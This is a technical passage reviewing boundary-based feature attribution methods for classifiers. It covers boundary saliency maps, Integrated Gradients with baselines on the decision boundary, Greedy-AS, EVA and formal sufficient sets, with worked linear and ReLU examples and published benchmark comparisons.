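Adding random noise is another way to measure closeness that takes little computation. Bell and colleagues define an input's persistence as the largest amount of Gaussian noise up to which the class stays the same with at least a chosen probability, usually 70%. In a linear two-class model, persistence is proportional to the distance to the boundary. At the 70% threshold, the noise's standard deviation in each feature can reach about 1.9 times that distance. Real boundaries can have narrow spikes that come very close to an input, and random noise will rarely hit one. Bell and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because persistence then describes the broader shape of the region around an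 input. But the nearest boundary point, on which a boundary explanation would be based, may be at the tip of such a spike.

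## Turning the nearest boundary into a map of features

A boundary search returns a single input on or just across the decision boundary. An analyst can turn that point into a saliency map in four ways: plot its displacement from the original input, plot the normal vector at the boundary point, fit a simple model to the classifier's decisions around the point, or integrate gradients along the line from the point to the original input.

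In the two-feature example, where A = 4x₁ + x₂, B = x₁ + 5x₂ and the input is (6, 2), plotting the displacement or the normal vector gives the same map apart from sign and scale. The displacement to the nearest boundary point, (4.8, 3.6), is (−1.2, +1.6), and the normal vector, (3, −4), points in the opposite direction. Under the ℓ2 norm, this holds wherever the boundary is smooth at the nearest point, because the shortest line to a smooth surface meets it at a right angle. It does not hold for other norms. Under ℓ1, for example, the displacement is (0, +2.5), while the normal vector is still (3, −4).

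The two maps can also disagree because the search stopped in the wrong place. In the ReLU example, B = x₁ + 5x₂ − 4·max(0, x₂ − 3), DeepFool stopped at (4, 3.6) and missed the nearest boundary point, (4, 3). Its displacement is (−2, +1.6), but the normal vector at (4, 3.6) is (3, 0), so the displacement map gives x₂ nearly as much weight as x₁, while the normal map gives it none. The displacement is 39 degrees away from the line through the normal vector. This angle is an easy check on any ℓ2 boundary point, since a large angle means that either a shorter change exists or the point lies at a corner. At the corner (4, 3), the gradient of the margin is (3, −4) on one side and (3, 0) on the other, and the true displacement of (−2, +1) is about 27 degrees from both lines.

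### Plotting the displacement

The displacement shows how much each feature must change, in that feature's own units. A positive entry means raising the feature moves the input towards the other class, so a map of the evidence for the current class needs the opposite signs.

Chapman-Rounds, Bhatt and colleagues (2021), in *FIMAP*, train a neural network to output the displacement directly, so each explanation takes one pass through a network instead of a search. They first train a surrogate network s to imitate the classifier's labels. The surrogate has gradients even if the classifier has none, as with a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. They then freeze the surrogate and train a second network, g, to minimise the following quantity over the whole data set:

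−log s(other class at x + g(x)) + λ‖g(x)‖²

The first term rewards a change of class, and the second penalises long displacements. For a linear classifier, the best g(x) lies along the true displacement, but its length depends on λ.

FIMAP's first test used 2,000 points from the standard data set of two interlocking crescents, classified by a random forest. The test compared FIMAP with LIME, a popular method that samples points around the input, gives nearby ones more weight, and fits a linear model to the classifier's output. With FIMAP's signs reversed, the average cosine similarity between the two explanations was 0.936, where 1 means the same direction. LIME took 214 seconds, while FIMAP took 53.5 seconds to train and then 0.013 seconds to produce all 2,000 explanations. FIMAP therefore saves time when an analyst needs many explanations of one classifier.

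Agreement with LIME in two dimensions doesn't show that the changes are minimal, and an example from handwritten digits suggests they aren't. To turn an 8 into a 3, the network removed part of the left-hand strokes, which makes visual sense. But the surrogate's probability for "3" rose from 0.0098 to 1.000, far beyond the 0.5 at which the class changes, so a smaller change in the same direction would have been enough. An analyst can correct the length of the change by bisection along the line back to the original digit, but this doesn't correct its direction.

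With census data, Chapman-Rounds and colleagues had to compare changes in numerical features with changes in categories. For one man, whom the classifier predicted to earn at most $50,000, the network raised his age from 36 to 40.5 and his weekly hours from 40 to 42.7, and changed his race from Black to White, which moved the prediction above $50,000. This is a useful warning about the classifier, but the ranking of age against race depends on the penalties for changing each. They set the penalty at 2.0 for categories and 0.1 for numerical features, after finding that a lower penalty for categories made the explanations uninformative. The surrogate also agreed with the classifier only 88% of the time, so some explanations may describe the surrogate's boundary rather than the classifier's.

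### Plotting the normal vector

Wang and colleagues define the Boundary-based Saliency Map as the gradient of the predicted class's score, taken at the nearest boundary point instead of at the input. To compute it:

1. Record the class c that the classifier assigns to the input x.
2. Find x′, the nearest input with a different class.
3. Compute the derivative of the score S_c with respect to each feature at x′.

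They present this map as the normal vector of the nearest piece of the boundary. That is correct for a two-class model with a single score whose sign decides the class, because the score is then the margin. But their definition covers networks with one raw score per class, where the gradient of S_c generally isn't perpendicular to the boundary.

In the two-feature example, the Boundary-based Saliency Map is (4, 1) instead of (3, −4). This is identical to the ordinary gradient map, so x₂ again wrongly appears as evidence for A over B. To correct the definition, we replace S_c in step 3 with the margin between c and the class on the other side of the boundary. Differentiating the softmax probability of A also works when only two classes have non-negligible probability, since its gradient at the boundary is (0.75, −1).

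The same substitution affects their Proposition 1, the bound on how far the gradient at the input can differ from the normal vector. Let g be the gradient map, x′ the nearest boundary point and n the normal vector there. If g changes by at most λ per unit of distance from x, at least as far out as x′, then

‖n − g(x)‖ ≤ λ‖x′ − x‖

The proof assumes that the normal vector n is the gradient of the network's score f at x′. If f is A's score in the linear example, the gradient never changes and λ is 0. The proposition then implies that n and g(x) are equal, but n is (3, −4) and g(x) is (4, 1), a distance of 5.1 apart. If f is the margin, both are (3, −4) and the proposition is true.

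Even with the margin, the bound can be too loose to help with a ReLU network, because gradients jump where a unit switches on or off. In the ReLU example, the margin's gradient jumps from (3, −4) to (3, 0) at x₂ = 3, a distance of 1 from the input. The jump has length 4, so λ must be at least 4. The boundary is 2.24 from the input, so the proposition allows a difference of 8.9, which is larger than the gradient itself.

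Wang and colleagues also examined SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an input. For a one-layer ReLU network, they argue that the difference between the smoothed gradients at the input and at the nearest boundary point is roughly proportional to 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. In a test on 500 images with ResNet-50, a much deeper network, the difference also fell as the noise grew. They recommend SmoothGrad when finding the boundary takes too much computation. The map then describes a smoothed version of the classifier, whose boundary may be in a different place from the original's.

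### Fitting a simple model around the boundary point

A single gradient describes the boundary poorly at a corner, and an analyst who sees only labels can't compute one. *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues, 2020) presents a three-step method for two-class models that avoids both problems.

1. Detection: take the nearest training points from the opposite class, bisect the line from the input to each one, and keep the closest boundary crossing, x_b.
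2. Simulation: generate new points around x_b, on both sides of the boundary, and ask the classifier for their labels.
3. Explanation: fit a logistic regression to the labelled points and use its coefficients as the map.

The number of samples needed to fill a sphere grows exponentially with the number of features. Instead, the method raises and lowers each feature of x_b by α, which gives two points per feature, and generates samples as random weighted averages of these points. It sets α to r times the distance from the input to x_b, and uses the r whose fitted direction reaches the boundary soonest. At the corner in the ReLU example, the fitted direction would lie between (3, −4) and (3, 0), and the best direction is (2, −1), the reverse of the displacement.

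LIME centres its samples on the input, so when the input is far from the boundary, its linear model may average over several parts of the boundary or describe changes in probability that never affect the decision. Vlassopoulos and colleagues object to explanations of this kind. They argue that someone refused a mortgage may not care what would have lowered the estimated risk of default from 0.62 to 0.61, but would probably care what would have changed the bank's decision.

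For images, the method runs the search in the latent space of a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. The method also trains linear models to recognise attributes that a user has labelled, such as smiling, and fits the explanation to those attributes instead of pixels.

To test the method against a known answer, they drew artificial irises from five parameters: petal length and width, sepal length and width, and colour. Two linear rules decided each flower's class, and a network learned the classes from the pictures with 98.75% test accuracy. On 50 test flowers, Vlassopoulos and colleagues compared the explanations with the coefficients of the rules:

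| Method | Similarity to the nearer rule | Similarity to the better-matching rule | Latent distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local boundary approximation | 0.858 | 0.925 | 0.6 |
| LIME, adapted to use attributes | 0.570 | 0.719 | 1.0 |
| CEM-MAF, which generates a contrasting image | 0.458 | 0.640 | 1.0 |
| One linear model for all flowers | 0.403 | 0.454 | 1.8 |

The similarities are strong evidence because the fitting didn't use the flowers' true rules. The shorter distance is less impressive because the method chooses r to shorten it. All 50 flowers also came from the 90% whose class stayed the same after compression and reconstruction, which favours every method that relies on the autoencoder.

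On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to separate smiling women from everyone else, the advantage in distance nearly disappeared, at 2.0 against 2.1 for the adapted LIME. Both methods showed that the classifier was responding to blurriness, which a map of individual pixels can't express. But the attributes depend on the user's labels. Vlassopoulos and colleagues point out that if every man in the labelled photographs has short hair, the attribute "male" will also measure hair length.

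### Integrating from the boundary to the input

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, divides the difference in a network's output between two inputs among the features. One is the input x and the other is a baseline x′, often an all-black image. The attribution of feature i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i at x′ + t(x − x′) dt

The integral is the average gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Multiplying it by the change in each feature gives attributions that add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Averaging along the line deals with saturation, where a feature has had its full effect and the gradient has fallen to zero. For f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), the gradient at x = 2 is zero, although raising x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Integrating from a baseline of 0 gives x an attribution of 1.

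Boundary-based Integrated Gradients uses the nearest boundary point as the baseline. Wang and colleagues proposed it because the normal vector describes only one piece of boundary, while even a small network has many pieces near an input. In a ReLU network, the integral adds up the gradients of all the activation regions on the line from the baseline to the input, weighting each gradient by the length of the line inside its region. They argue that a nearby baseline keeps the explanation local, because a distant one brings in boundaries that have little to do with the decision. But the baseline is the only boundary point on the line, since anything closer to the input has the original class. The other gradients are therefore normal to extensions of boundary pieces, which may not be part of the real boundary.

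Another advantage of integrating the margin is that the attributions add up to the margin at the input, because the margin is zero on the boundary. In the linear example, moving from the boundary point (4.8, 3.6) to the input (6, 2) changes the features by +1.2 and −1.6. Multiplying these changes by the gradient (3, −4) gives attributions of 3.6 and 6.4, which sum to the margin of 10.

The choice of boundary point matters a great deal. The nearest points under the other norms are also on the boundary, and so is (0, 0), because both classes score 0 there.

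| Starting point | Reason for choosing it | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4.8, 3.6) | nearest in ℓ2 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| (6, 4.5) | nearest in ℓ1 | 0 | 10 |
| (4.57, 3.43) | nearest in ℓ∞ | 4.29 | 5.71 |
| (0, 0) | all features zero | 18 | −8 |

All four rows are complete explanations of the same margin. Measured from (0, 0), x₂ counts against A because it is above zero, but measured from the nearest ℓ2 boundary point, it counts in favour of A because it is lower than at that point. Both explanations are valid, but a caption should name the starting point.

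In a linear classifier, the attributions from the nearest boundary point in ℓ2 distance are m·w_i²/‖w‖², where m is the margin and w its gradient. They can't be negative, so the reader can't tell from them whether to raise or lower a feature. The displacement shows this, so it makes sense to present the two together.

The definition by Wang and colleagues again uses the score of one class. From the same boundary point, A's score gives attributions of 4.8 and −1.6. They sum to 3.2, which is how much lower A's score is at the boundary point than at the input. They rank the features in the opposite order from the margin's attributions.

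Integration can reduce the harm from an inaccurate search. In the ReLU example, the normal vector at DeepFool's point, (4, 3.6), is (3, 0), which gives x₂ no weight. Integrating the margin from there to the input gives attributions of 6 and 4, the same as integrating from the true nearest point, (4, 3), because changing x₂ from 3.6 to 3 has no effect on the margin. In general the two results would differ, but a small error in the starting point can't change an integral as abruptly as it changes a gradient at a kink.

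### How the two methods performed on ImageNet

Wang and colleagues tested their methods on 1,500 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, using a standard ResNet-50 and a robust one. A robust model is one that someone has trained so that small changes don't alter its decision. The photographs came with a box around each object, and every box covered less than 80% of the picture. The four metrics all reward maps that fit the box:

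- Localisation is the overlap between the box and the pixels with positive attributions, as a share of the area that the two cover together.
- Energy is the share of all positive attribution that falls inside the box.
- Positive percentage is the positive share of the total attribution inside the box, ignoring signs in the total.
- Concentration is higher when the attribution inside the box lies close to its own centre.

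| Method | Localisation | Energy | Positive percentage | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard model** | | | | |
| Boundary-based Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 4.35 |
| Integrated Gradients, fixed baseline | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 3.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 4.06 |
| Boundary-based Saliency Map | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 3.88 |
| Gradient map | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 3.92 |
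| **Robust model** | | | | |
| Boundary-based Integrated Gradients | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 5.03 |
| Integrated Gradients, fixed baseline | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 4.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 4.23 |
| Boundary-based Saliency Map | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 4.12 |
| Gradient map | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 4.10 |

On the standard model, the integrated method performed best on every metric except energy, where SmoothGrad was slightly better. The Boundary-based Saliency Map did no better than the plain gradient map. Wang and colleagues conclude that a single piece of boundary may not be enough to capture the relevant features. Using one class score instead of the margin may also explain the result, and their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

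The jump in positive percentage from about 0.5 to 0.87 is the most striking result in the table but the least persuasive. Starting from the nearest boundary point tends to make attributions positive wherever they fall, as the linear formula shows. The metric is computed only inside the box, so a map that was positive over the entire picture would also score highly. Wang and colleagues suggest that the choice of starting point may explain part of the gain in positive percentage and concentration. The gains in localisation and energy are better evidence, but they are modest on the standard model. A box is also only a rough guide to what a network uses.

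The boundary search adds another uncertainty. On the standard ImageNet model, it found an input of another class in only 72.1% of cases. In the rest, the program used the last point from the first attack it had tried, which the model still assigned to the original class. More than a quarter of the boundary maps therefore started from points that hadn't reached the boundary, which could have improved or worsened the scores.

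The experiment also measured the average ℓ2 difference between the ordinary maps and their boundary versions. The table gives the results on ImageNet for the standard model and three robust ones, which differ in the norm and size of the changes used in training.

| Maps compared | Standard | Robust, ℓ2 up to 3 | Robust, ℓ∞ up to 4/255 | Robust, ℓ∞ up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map and Boundary-based Saliency Map | 8.48 | 0.41 | 2.25 | 1.61 |
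| Integrated Gradients and its boundary version | 17.07 | 0.69 | 1.74 | 1.45 |

Wang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that ordinary maps follow the nearby boundary much more closely in robust models, and that this is why those maps look clearer. They recommend putting the effort into training a robust model, then using maps that need no boundary search. But the comparison doesn't adjust for the length of the gradients. Dividing all of a network's scores by 20 would shrink both differences twentyfold without moving the boundary or changing the direction of any gradient. If robust models have smaller gradients, some of the drop in the table comes from that. The angle between the maps would be a better measure.

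Within the standard model, images whose gradient map was closer to the boundary map tended to have better localisation and energy scores, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.46. The correlations with positive percentage and concentration were −0.19 and 0.07. These results moderately support the idea that a gradient map works best when it resembles the boundary map.

A photograph of a black dog and a white dog shows why it helps to avoid a fixed baseline. The network classified the photograph as a Labrador retriever. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline attributed much of the prediction to the white dog, because a pixel that matches the baseline gets an attribution of zero. The boundary-based version attributed most of it to the black dog. When Wang and colleagues removed the black dog, the prediction changed to English foxhound, but removing the white dog left the prediction unchanged.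 Removing each dog is a good test of the explanation, though it covers only one photograph.

### Following the attack's own path

A feature map can also be computed along a path other than the straight line between an input and an input of another class. *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration* (Pan, Li and Zhu, 2021) proposes Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI), which runs a PGD attack and sums gradients along the attack's path, multiplying the gradient at each step by the change in each feature. The method needs no hand-picked baseline, because the attack finds one. The documentation of *TF AGI*, an independent implementation, describes the resulting map as showing what separates the predicted class from many adversarial classes at once, so the map doesn't isolate the contrast with any one class.

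In a nonlinear model, different paths between the same two points can give different attributions, whereas in a linear model only the endpoint matters. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with f(x, y) = min(x, y) and a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Although the function treats x and y identically, a path that first raises x to 1 and then y to 1 gives y all the credit, because the output rises only during the second stage. A straight line gives x and y half each. Wang and colleagues also found no guarantee that PGD's winding path ends at a close boundary point.

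On the standard model, Adversarial Gradient Integration scored 0.33 for localisation and 0.48 for energy, both lower than the boundary-based straight-line method. On the robust model, it matched the straight-line method on localisation, at 0.39, but scored lower on energy, at 0.64 against 0.74.

The attack path did better in a later comparison. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration*, scored maps on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and five networks, without using boxes. The insertion score measures how strongly the network predicts the class as pixels are added back to the picture, most important first, so higher is better. The deletion score measures the same thing as pixels are removed in the same order, so lower is better. Each cell below gives the insertion score, then the deletion score.

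| Network | Integrated Gradients | Boundary-based version | Adversarial Gradient Integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.227 / 0.027 | 0.357 / 0.036 | 0.423 / 0.042 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.112 / 0.023 | 0.227 / 0.040 | 0.379 / 0.045 |
| VGG16 | 0.069 / 0.016 | 0.175 / 0.029 | 0.273 / 0.031 |
| MaxViT-T | 0.530 / 0.172 | 0.527 / 0.176 | 0.608 / 0.166 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.346 / 0.051 | 0.422 / 0.093 | 0.425 / 0.069 |

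The boundary-based version beat ordinary Integrated Gradients on insertion for four of the five networks but lost on deletion for all five. Adversarial Gradient Integration had the best insertion score of the three on every network, reversing the ranking that Wang and colleagues got from boxes. Zhu and colleagues consider insertion more important because removing pixels can mislead a network much as an adversarial change does. If the two scores are weighted equally, there is no clear winner, and neither experiment shows that one of these methods is generally better.

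Zhu and colleagues' own method, AttEXplore++, also integrates along an attack path, but uses attacks that tend to fool other networks as well. They consider minimal changes too fragile and want to cross more general boundaries. On ResNet-50, the insertion score rose from 0.302 with ordinary PGD to 0.438 with GRA, one of these transferable attacks. AttEXplore++ had the highest insertion score on four of the networks, while SmoothGrad did better on MaxViT-T. The gains are large, but they come from no longer seeking the nearest boundary point. A change that fools many networks probably involves features they share, so the map may be less informative about one particular network's boundary.

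### Baselines on the boundary in recent work

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) confirms that the baseline can matter more than the method. It tested Integrated Gradients on 500 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-18, using DiffID, a measure where higher is better. The score was 0.156 with an all-zero baseline, 0.272 with an average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the input. The paper's own method, which replaces the straight line with a path that adds coarse structure before fine detail, varied only between 0.314 and 0.345. The comparison didn't include a baseline on the decision boundary.

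Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) argue in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* that the baseline should lie on the decision boundary. They say a baseline should be neutral, which for a two-class network means a probability of 0.5 for each class. It should also lie within the distribution of the data, because the trained network's behaviour is unreliable elsewhere, and it should be the closest such point to the input. A line from a distant boundary point may cross the boundary again on its way to the input, and the integral then includes gradients from the second crossing that are unrelated to the starting point.

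The line from an input to the nearest boundary point overall can't cross the boundary anywhere else, but that point may lie outside the data. The nearest boundary point inside the data is then farther away, and the line to it may well cross the boundary a second time. An analyst who follows the guidelines should check the predicted class at several points along that line.

Morasso and colleagues find candidates by starting from a data point and repeatedly stepping towards a randomly chosen example of the class with the lower probability. The steps shrink as the probability approaches 0.5. Drawing real examples keeps the search near the data. Their proof shows that the steps vanish only at the boundary, but not that the search always reaches it. They acknowledge that the search can loop when there are few examples to draw from, and they add a factor that shrinks the steps over time. If this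 factor shrinks them too quickly, the search can stall before reaching the boundary.

The search worked on the four synthetic data sets used to test it: two with two features, one with three, and one of 2,500 simulated brain images with 5,290 features, 53 of which carried information about the class. For the two-feature data sets, the boundary points matched those from SplineCAM, a program that computes a network's boundary exactly. For the other two, the points lay between the classes in two-dimensional projections.

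The evidence that the resulting maps are better is weaker. With the nearest boundary point as the baseline, all the attributions were positive, while distant or random baselines gave a mixture of signs. Morasso and colleagues treat this as evidence of reliability, but a linear classifier gives non-negative attributions from its nearest ℓ2 boundary point whatever its weights are, so positive signs don't confirm that the map highlights the right features. A stronger test would count how many of the 53 informative features ranked near the top. Morasso and colleagues also advise inspecting the average gradient and the change in each feature separately, which is sound because multiplying the two hides the direction of the change.

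Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, take the opposite position and recommend an all-zero input. They would prefer a baseline whose output is also zero, but think it is almost impossible to work backwards from a desired output to an input. Their main example is an object detector, which outputs the coordinates of a box as well as class scores. An input that makes all those coordinates zero may be hard to find. The objection is weaker for a classifier, because boundary searches routinely find inputs where two scores are equal. An all-zero baseline is the same for every input, which makes maps of different pictures easier to compare. Its drawback is that black pixels can receive no credit, as in the photograph of the two dogs.

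*FRInGe* (2026) describes a compromise from earlier research that averages the attributions over many baselines, usually drawn from the data. This makes the map depend less on any single baseline, but it also makes it less clear what the input is being compared with. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), a study of models that predict quantities instead of classes, treats an explicit baseline as a potential advantage because it "states the question being asked". It also warns against baselines that could never occur in reality, such as the average state of a physical system that never passes through its average. The nearest boundary point to a photograph can be similarly unrealistic, because it is usually the photograph plus a faint pattern that no camera would produce.

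## Ranking features by how far they alone must change

Another way to define saliency uses only distances. The analyst lets some features change, holds the rest fixed, and measures the distance to the boundary under that restriction. If a small change to a few features changes the class, those features matter to the decision.

In the two-feature example, where A = 4x₁ + x₂, B = x₁ + 5x₂ and the input is (6, 2), the boundary is 3.33 away if only x₁ can change, 2.5 away if only x₂ can, and 2 away if both can. Feature x₂ ranks first because it needs the smaller change. In a linear two-class classifier, the ℓ2 distance with only the features in a set S free is

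d(S) = m / ‖w_S‖

where m is the margin and w_S holds the entries of its gradient that belong to S. It follows that the values of 1/d² add up across features: 0.09 for x₁ and 0.16 for x₂ make 0.25, which is 1/2². The single-feature distances therefore determine the distance for every larger set, and they rank the features exactly as the margin's gradient does if we ignore its signs.

Single-feature rankings can mislead when the classifier is nonlinear. In the ReLU example, B = x₁ + 5x₂ − 4·max(0, x₂ − 3), raising x₂ to 3 cuts A's lead from 10 to 6, and raising it further has no effect. Changing x₂ alone can't reach the boundary, so x₂ would look unimportant in a single-feature ranking. But the distance to the boundary is 3.33 when only x₁ changes and 2.24 when both features change.

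Single-feature distances are useless when no feature can change the class alone. Suppose a classifier chooses class A whenever at least one of two features is above 1, and both are currently 2. Changing either feature alone leaves the class at A, but lowering both by 1 reaches the boundary, at a distance of 1.41.

### Two scores for a set of features

Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, built two scores from restricted distances. For any set of features S, they define

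Robustness-S = the smallest ‖δ‖ such that x + δ has a different class and δ is zero outside S

Two scores evaluate an explanation's choice of important features. The first is the distance to the decision boundary when only the features considered important can change. It should be small, because changing important features should easily alter the class. The second is the distance when only the remaining features can change. It should be large, because the class should be hard to alter while the important features stay fixed. In the linear example, the scores are 2.5 and 3.33 if x₂ is considered the important feature. Choosing x₁ instead swaps the scores, making both worse.

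In a linear two-class model under ℓ2, the two scores always favour the same set of a given size, because 1/d² for the set and 1/d² for the rest have a fixed sum. In general they can disagree. In the either-or classifier, keeping either feature at 2 guarantees class A. If we name only one feature, freeing it therefore never changes the class, which is the worst possible result on the score that frees the named set. Freeing the other feature never changes the class either, which is the best possible result on the score that frees the rest.

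The restricted distance needs no baseline, so it can rank black pixels as important. For example, it can highlight the empty area at the upper left of a handwritten 7, where extra ink would turn the 7 into a 9.

Hsieh and colleagues estimate the distances with projected gradient descent, resetting the fixed features after each step and using a binary search over the size of the change. Since this kind of attack can only overestimate a distance, a small distance found when the important features are free to change is more trustworthy than a large one found when the other features are free to change.

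### Choosing features together

To build an explanation that does well on these scores, a greedy algorithm starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the feature that most improves the chosen score. This can fail when the score is computed by freeing the important features. In the either-or classifier, the algorithm has no basis for choosing its first feature, because freeing either of the two features alone improves the score no more than freeing one the classifier ignores.

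Hsieh and colleagues get round this with a variant called Greedy-AS. At each round it:

1. draws random subsets of the features not yet chosen;
2. adds each subset to the chosen set and measures the restricted distance;
3. fits a linear regression that predicts the distance from which features the subset contained;
4. adds the features with the best coefficients.

With all possible subsets, each coefficient equals the feature's Banzhaf value, a measure from voting theory. This is the average effect of adding the feature to a random subset of the others. For example, we can add a third feature that the either-or classifier ignores and record the distance as 10 whenever the boundary is out of reach. Freeing x₁ then lowers the distance from 10 to 1.41 if x₂ is also free and does nothing otherwise, so its average effect is −4.3. The average effect is also −4.3 for x₂ and is zero for the ignored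 feature.

The experiments used 5,000 subsets per round and added 5% of the features at a time. For each method, Hsieh and colleagues plotted the scores as the important set grew from 5% to 45% of the features, then took the area under the curve. The table gives averages over 100 images for a digit network and a ResNet trained on ImageNet.

| Method | Digits, important features free (lower is better) | Digits, the rest free (higher is better) | ImageNet, important features free (lower is better) | ImageNet, the rest free (higher is better) |
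|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 82.81 | 98.01 | 43.97 | 31.62 |
| One regression, no rounds | 83.59 | 86.37 | 47.07 | 24.54 |
| Plain greedy | 171.56 | 83.57 | 58.45 | 21.16 |
| Gradient map | 91.72 | 88.00 | 45.53 | 27.13 |
| Integrated Gradients | 91.97 | 85.98 | 46.28 | 26.01 |
| SHAP | 101.49 | 75.48 | 60.02 | 18.25 |
| Random order | 193.75 | 64.44 | 56.11 | 17.98 |

SHAP divides a prediction among features by averaging over combinations of them. Plain greedy did slightly worse than a random order on ImageNet when the important features were free to change, which shows how much interactions matter. Greedy-AS scored best in every column, but it was designed to optimise these scores. Its lead over the ordinary gradient map in that ImageNet column is only about 3%, so a user who needs a quick ranking loses little by using the gradient map.

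The method also did well on a text classifier and on most insertion and deletion tests. It can also measure saliency for a specific contrast class by counting only changes that lead to that class.

### Replacing the attack with verified bounds

Greedy-AS needs tens of thousands of attacks per explanation, and any of them may fail. Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, replace the attacks with a verifier, which calculates limits on the network's scores that hold for every permitted change. Their method, EVA, fixes the size of the change and asks how far another class could get ahead. They call this quantity the adversarial overlap:

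overlap = the largest value of (score of another class − score of the predicted class) within the permitted changes

The importance of a group of features is the drop in overlap when those features can't change. If each feature in the linear example can change by up to 2, B can gain at most 6 through x₁ and 8 through x₂. B starts 10 behind, so the overlap is 4. Fixing x₁ reduces the overlap to −2, and fixing x₂ reduces it to −4. The importances are therefore 6 and 8, and x₂ ranks above x₁, as before.

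EVA bounds the overlap by subtracting the lowest possible score of the predicted class from the highest possible score of the other class. These two extremes can occur at different inputs. In the example, B is highest at (8, 4) and A is lowest at (4, 0), which gives a bound of 12, while the overlap itself is 4. The resulting importances are 10 and 12.

The ranking is still correct here, but it won't always be. If we add 10x₁ to both scores, every decision stays the same, but the importances become 50 and 12, so x₁ appears to matter about four times as much as x₂. The gradient of a single class score has the same weakness. Having the verifier bound the margin directly avoids the problem.

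A bound of zero or less proves that no permitted change alters the class. The importance score is not guaranteed in this way, because it is the difference between two upper bounds, either of which may be loose. Fel and colleagues found that tightness matters in practice. On the digits, a better combination of verification techniques lowered the average bound from 4.58 to 1.55 and improved the deletion score from 0.148 to 0.089.

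They compared EVA with ten other methods, dividing each image into a 12 × 12 grid and scoring whole cells. The times below are for 500 explanations, or 100 on ImageNet. Lower is better for deletion and the restricted distance.

| Data | Method | Deletion | Insertion | Distance, important features free | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | EVA | 0.089 | 0.736 | 0.069 | 1.29 |
| | Greedy-AS | 0.260 | 0.497 | 0.061 | 335 |
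| | Gradient map | 0.193 | 0.633 | 0.071 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | EVA | 0.164 | 0.290 | 0.025 | 12.7 |
| | Greedy-AS | 0.205 | 0.264 | 0.013 | 4,618 |
| | Gradient map | 0.171 | 0.172 | 0.026 | 0.16 |
| ImageNet | EVA | 0.070 | 0.289 | 0.758 | 6,454 |
| | Greedy-AS | 0.088 | 0.047 | 0.612 | 18,005 |
| | Gradient map | 0.057 | 0.126 | 0.769 | 0.36 |

EVA is far faster than Greedy-AS, and on the two smaller data sets it has better deletion and insertion scores than either rival in the table. But it barely beats the gradient map on the restricted distance. Greedy-AS does best on that measure, perhaps partly because the test uses the same attack that Greedy-AS uses to choose features. The insertion scores of Greedy-AS on the digits and ImageNet are the lowest of all the methods compared, whereas Hsieh and colleagues had found them the highest. Both teams filled the missing pixels with random values,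 so something else must explain the difference, perhaps the networks or the grid.

The ImageNet results come from a hybrid method that lacks the guarantee. It samples changed images, records the range of values at the network's second-to-last layer, and applies the verifier only from there on. The earlier layers, which make up nearly all of the network, are unverified because sampling can miss the worst case.

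### Feature sets with a proof

Formal methods look for a sufficient set, a set of features whose present values guarantee the class no matter how the other features change within some radius ε. A set is sufficient exactly when the restricted distance with the other features free is greater than ε. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one feature from it breaks the guarantee. It is minimum if no sufficient set has fewer features.

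The answer depends on the radius, as the linear example shows under ℓ2:

| Radius ε | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|
| below 2 | the empty set, because no change within the radius alters the class |
| between 2 and 2.5 | {x₁} or {x₂} |
| between 2.5 and 3.33 | {x₂} |
| above 3.33 | {x₁, x₂} |

A contrastive set, the counterpart of a sufficient set, is a set of features that can change the class within the radius while all others stay fixed. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) shows that the two kinds of set determine each other. A set is minimal sufficient exactly when it shares a feature with every contrastive set and would no longer do so if any of its features were removed. At a radius of 2.2, the only contrastive set is {x₁, x₂}, so either feature alone is sufficient. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) gives algorithms for finding the smallest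 contrastive sets and for listing sets of both kinds, which an analyst can use to score each feature.

The standard way to find a minimal sufficient set starts with every feature fixed. For each feature in turn, the program uses a verifier to check whether the class is still guaranteed when that feature is free along with those already freed. If so, the feature stays free. Otherwise, it is fixed again and kept in the explanation. This takes one query per feature, or 784 for a small digit image, and even a single query can be slow. The resulting set can also depend on the order of the queries. At a radius of 2.2 in the example, the result is {x₂} if x₁ is tested first and {x₁} if x₂ is tested first.

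Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, speed up the queries by merging neurons that behave alike. The smaller network outputs a range for each score that is certain to contain the original network's score, so any set of features sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If a query fails, the program runs the input that caused the failure through the original network. If the class changes there too, the feature belongs in the explanation. Otherwise the program splits some of the merged neurons and tries again.

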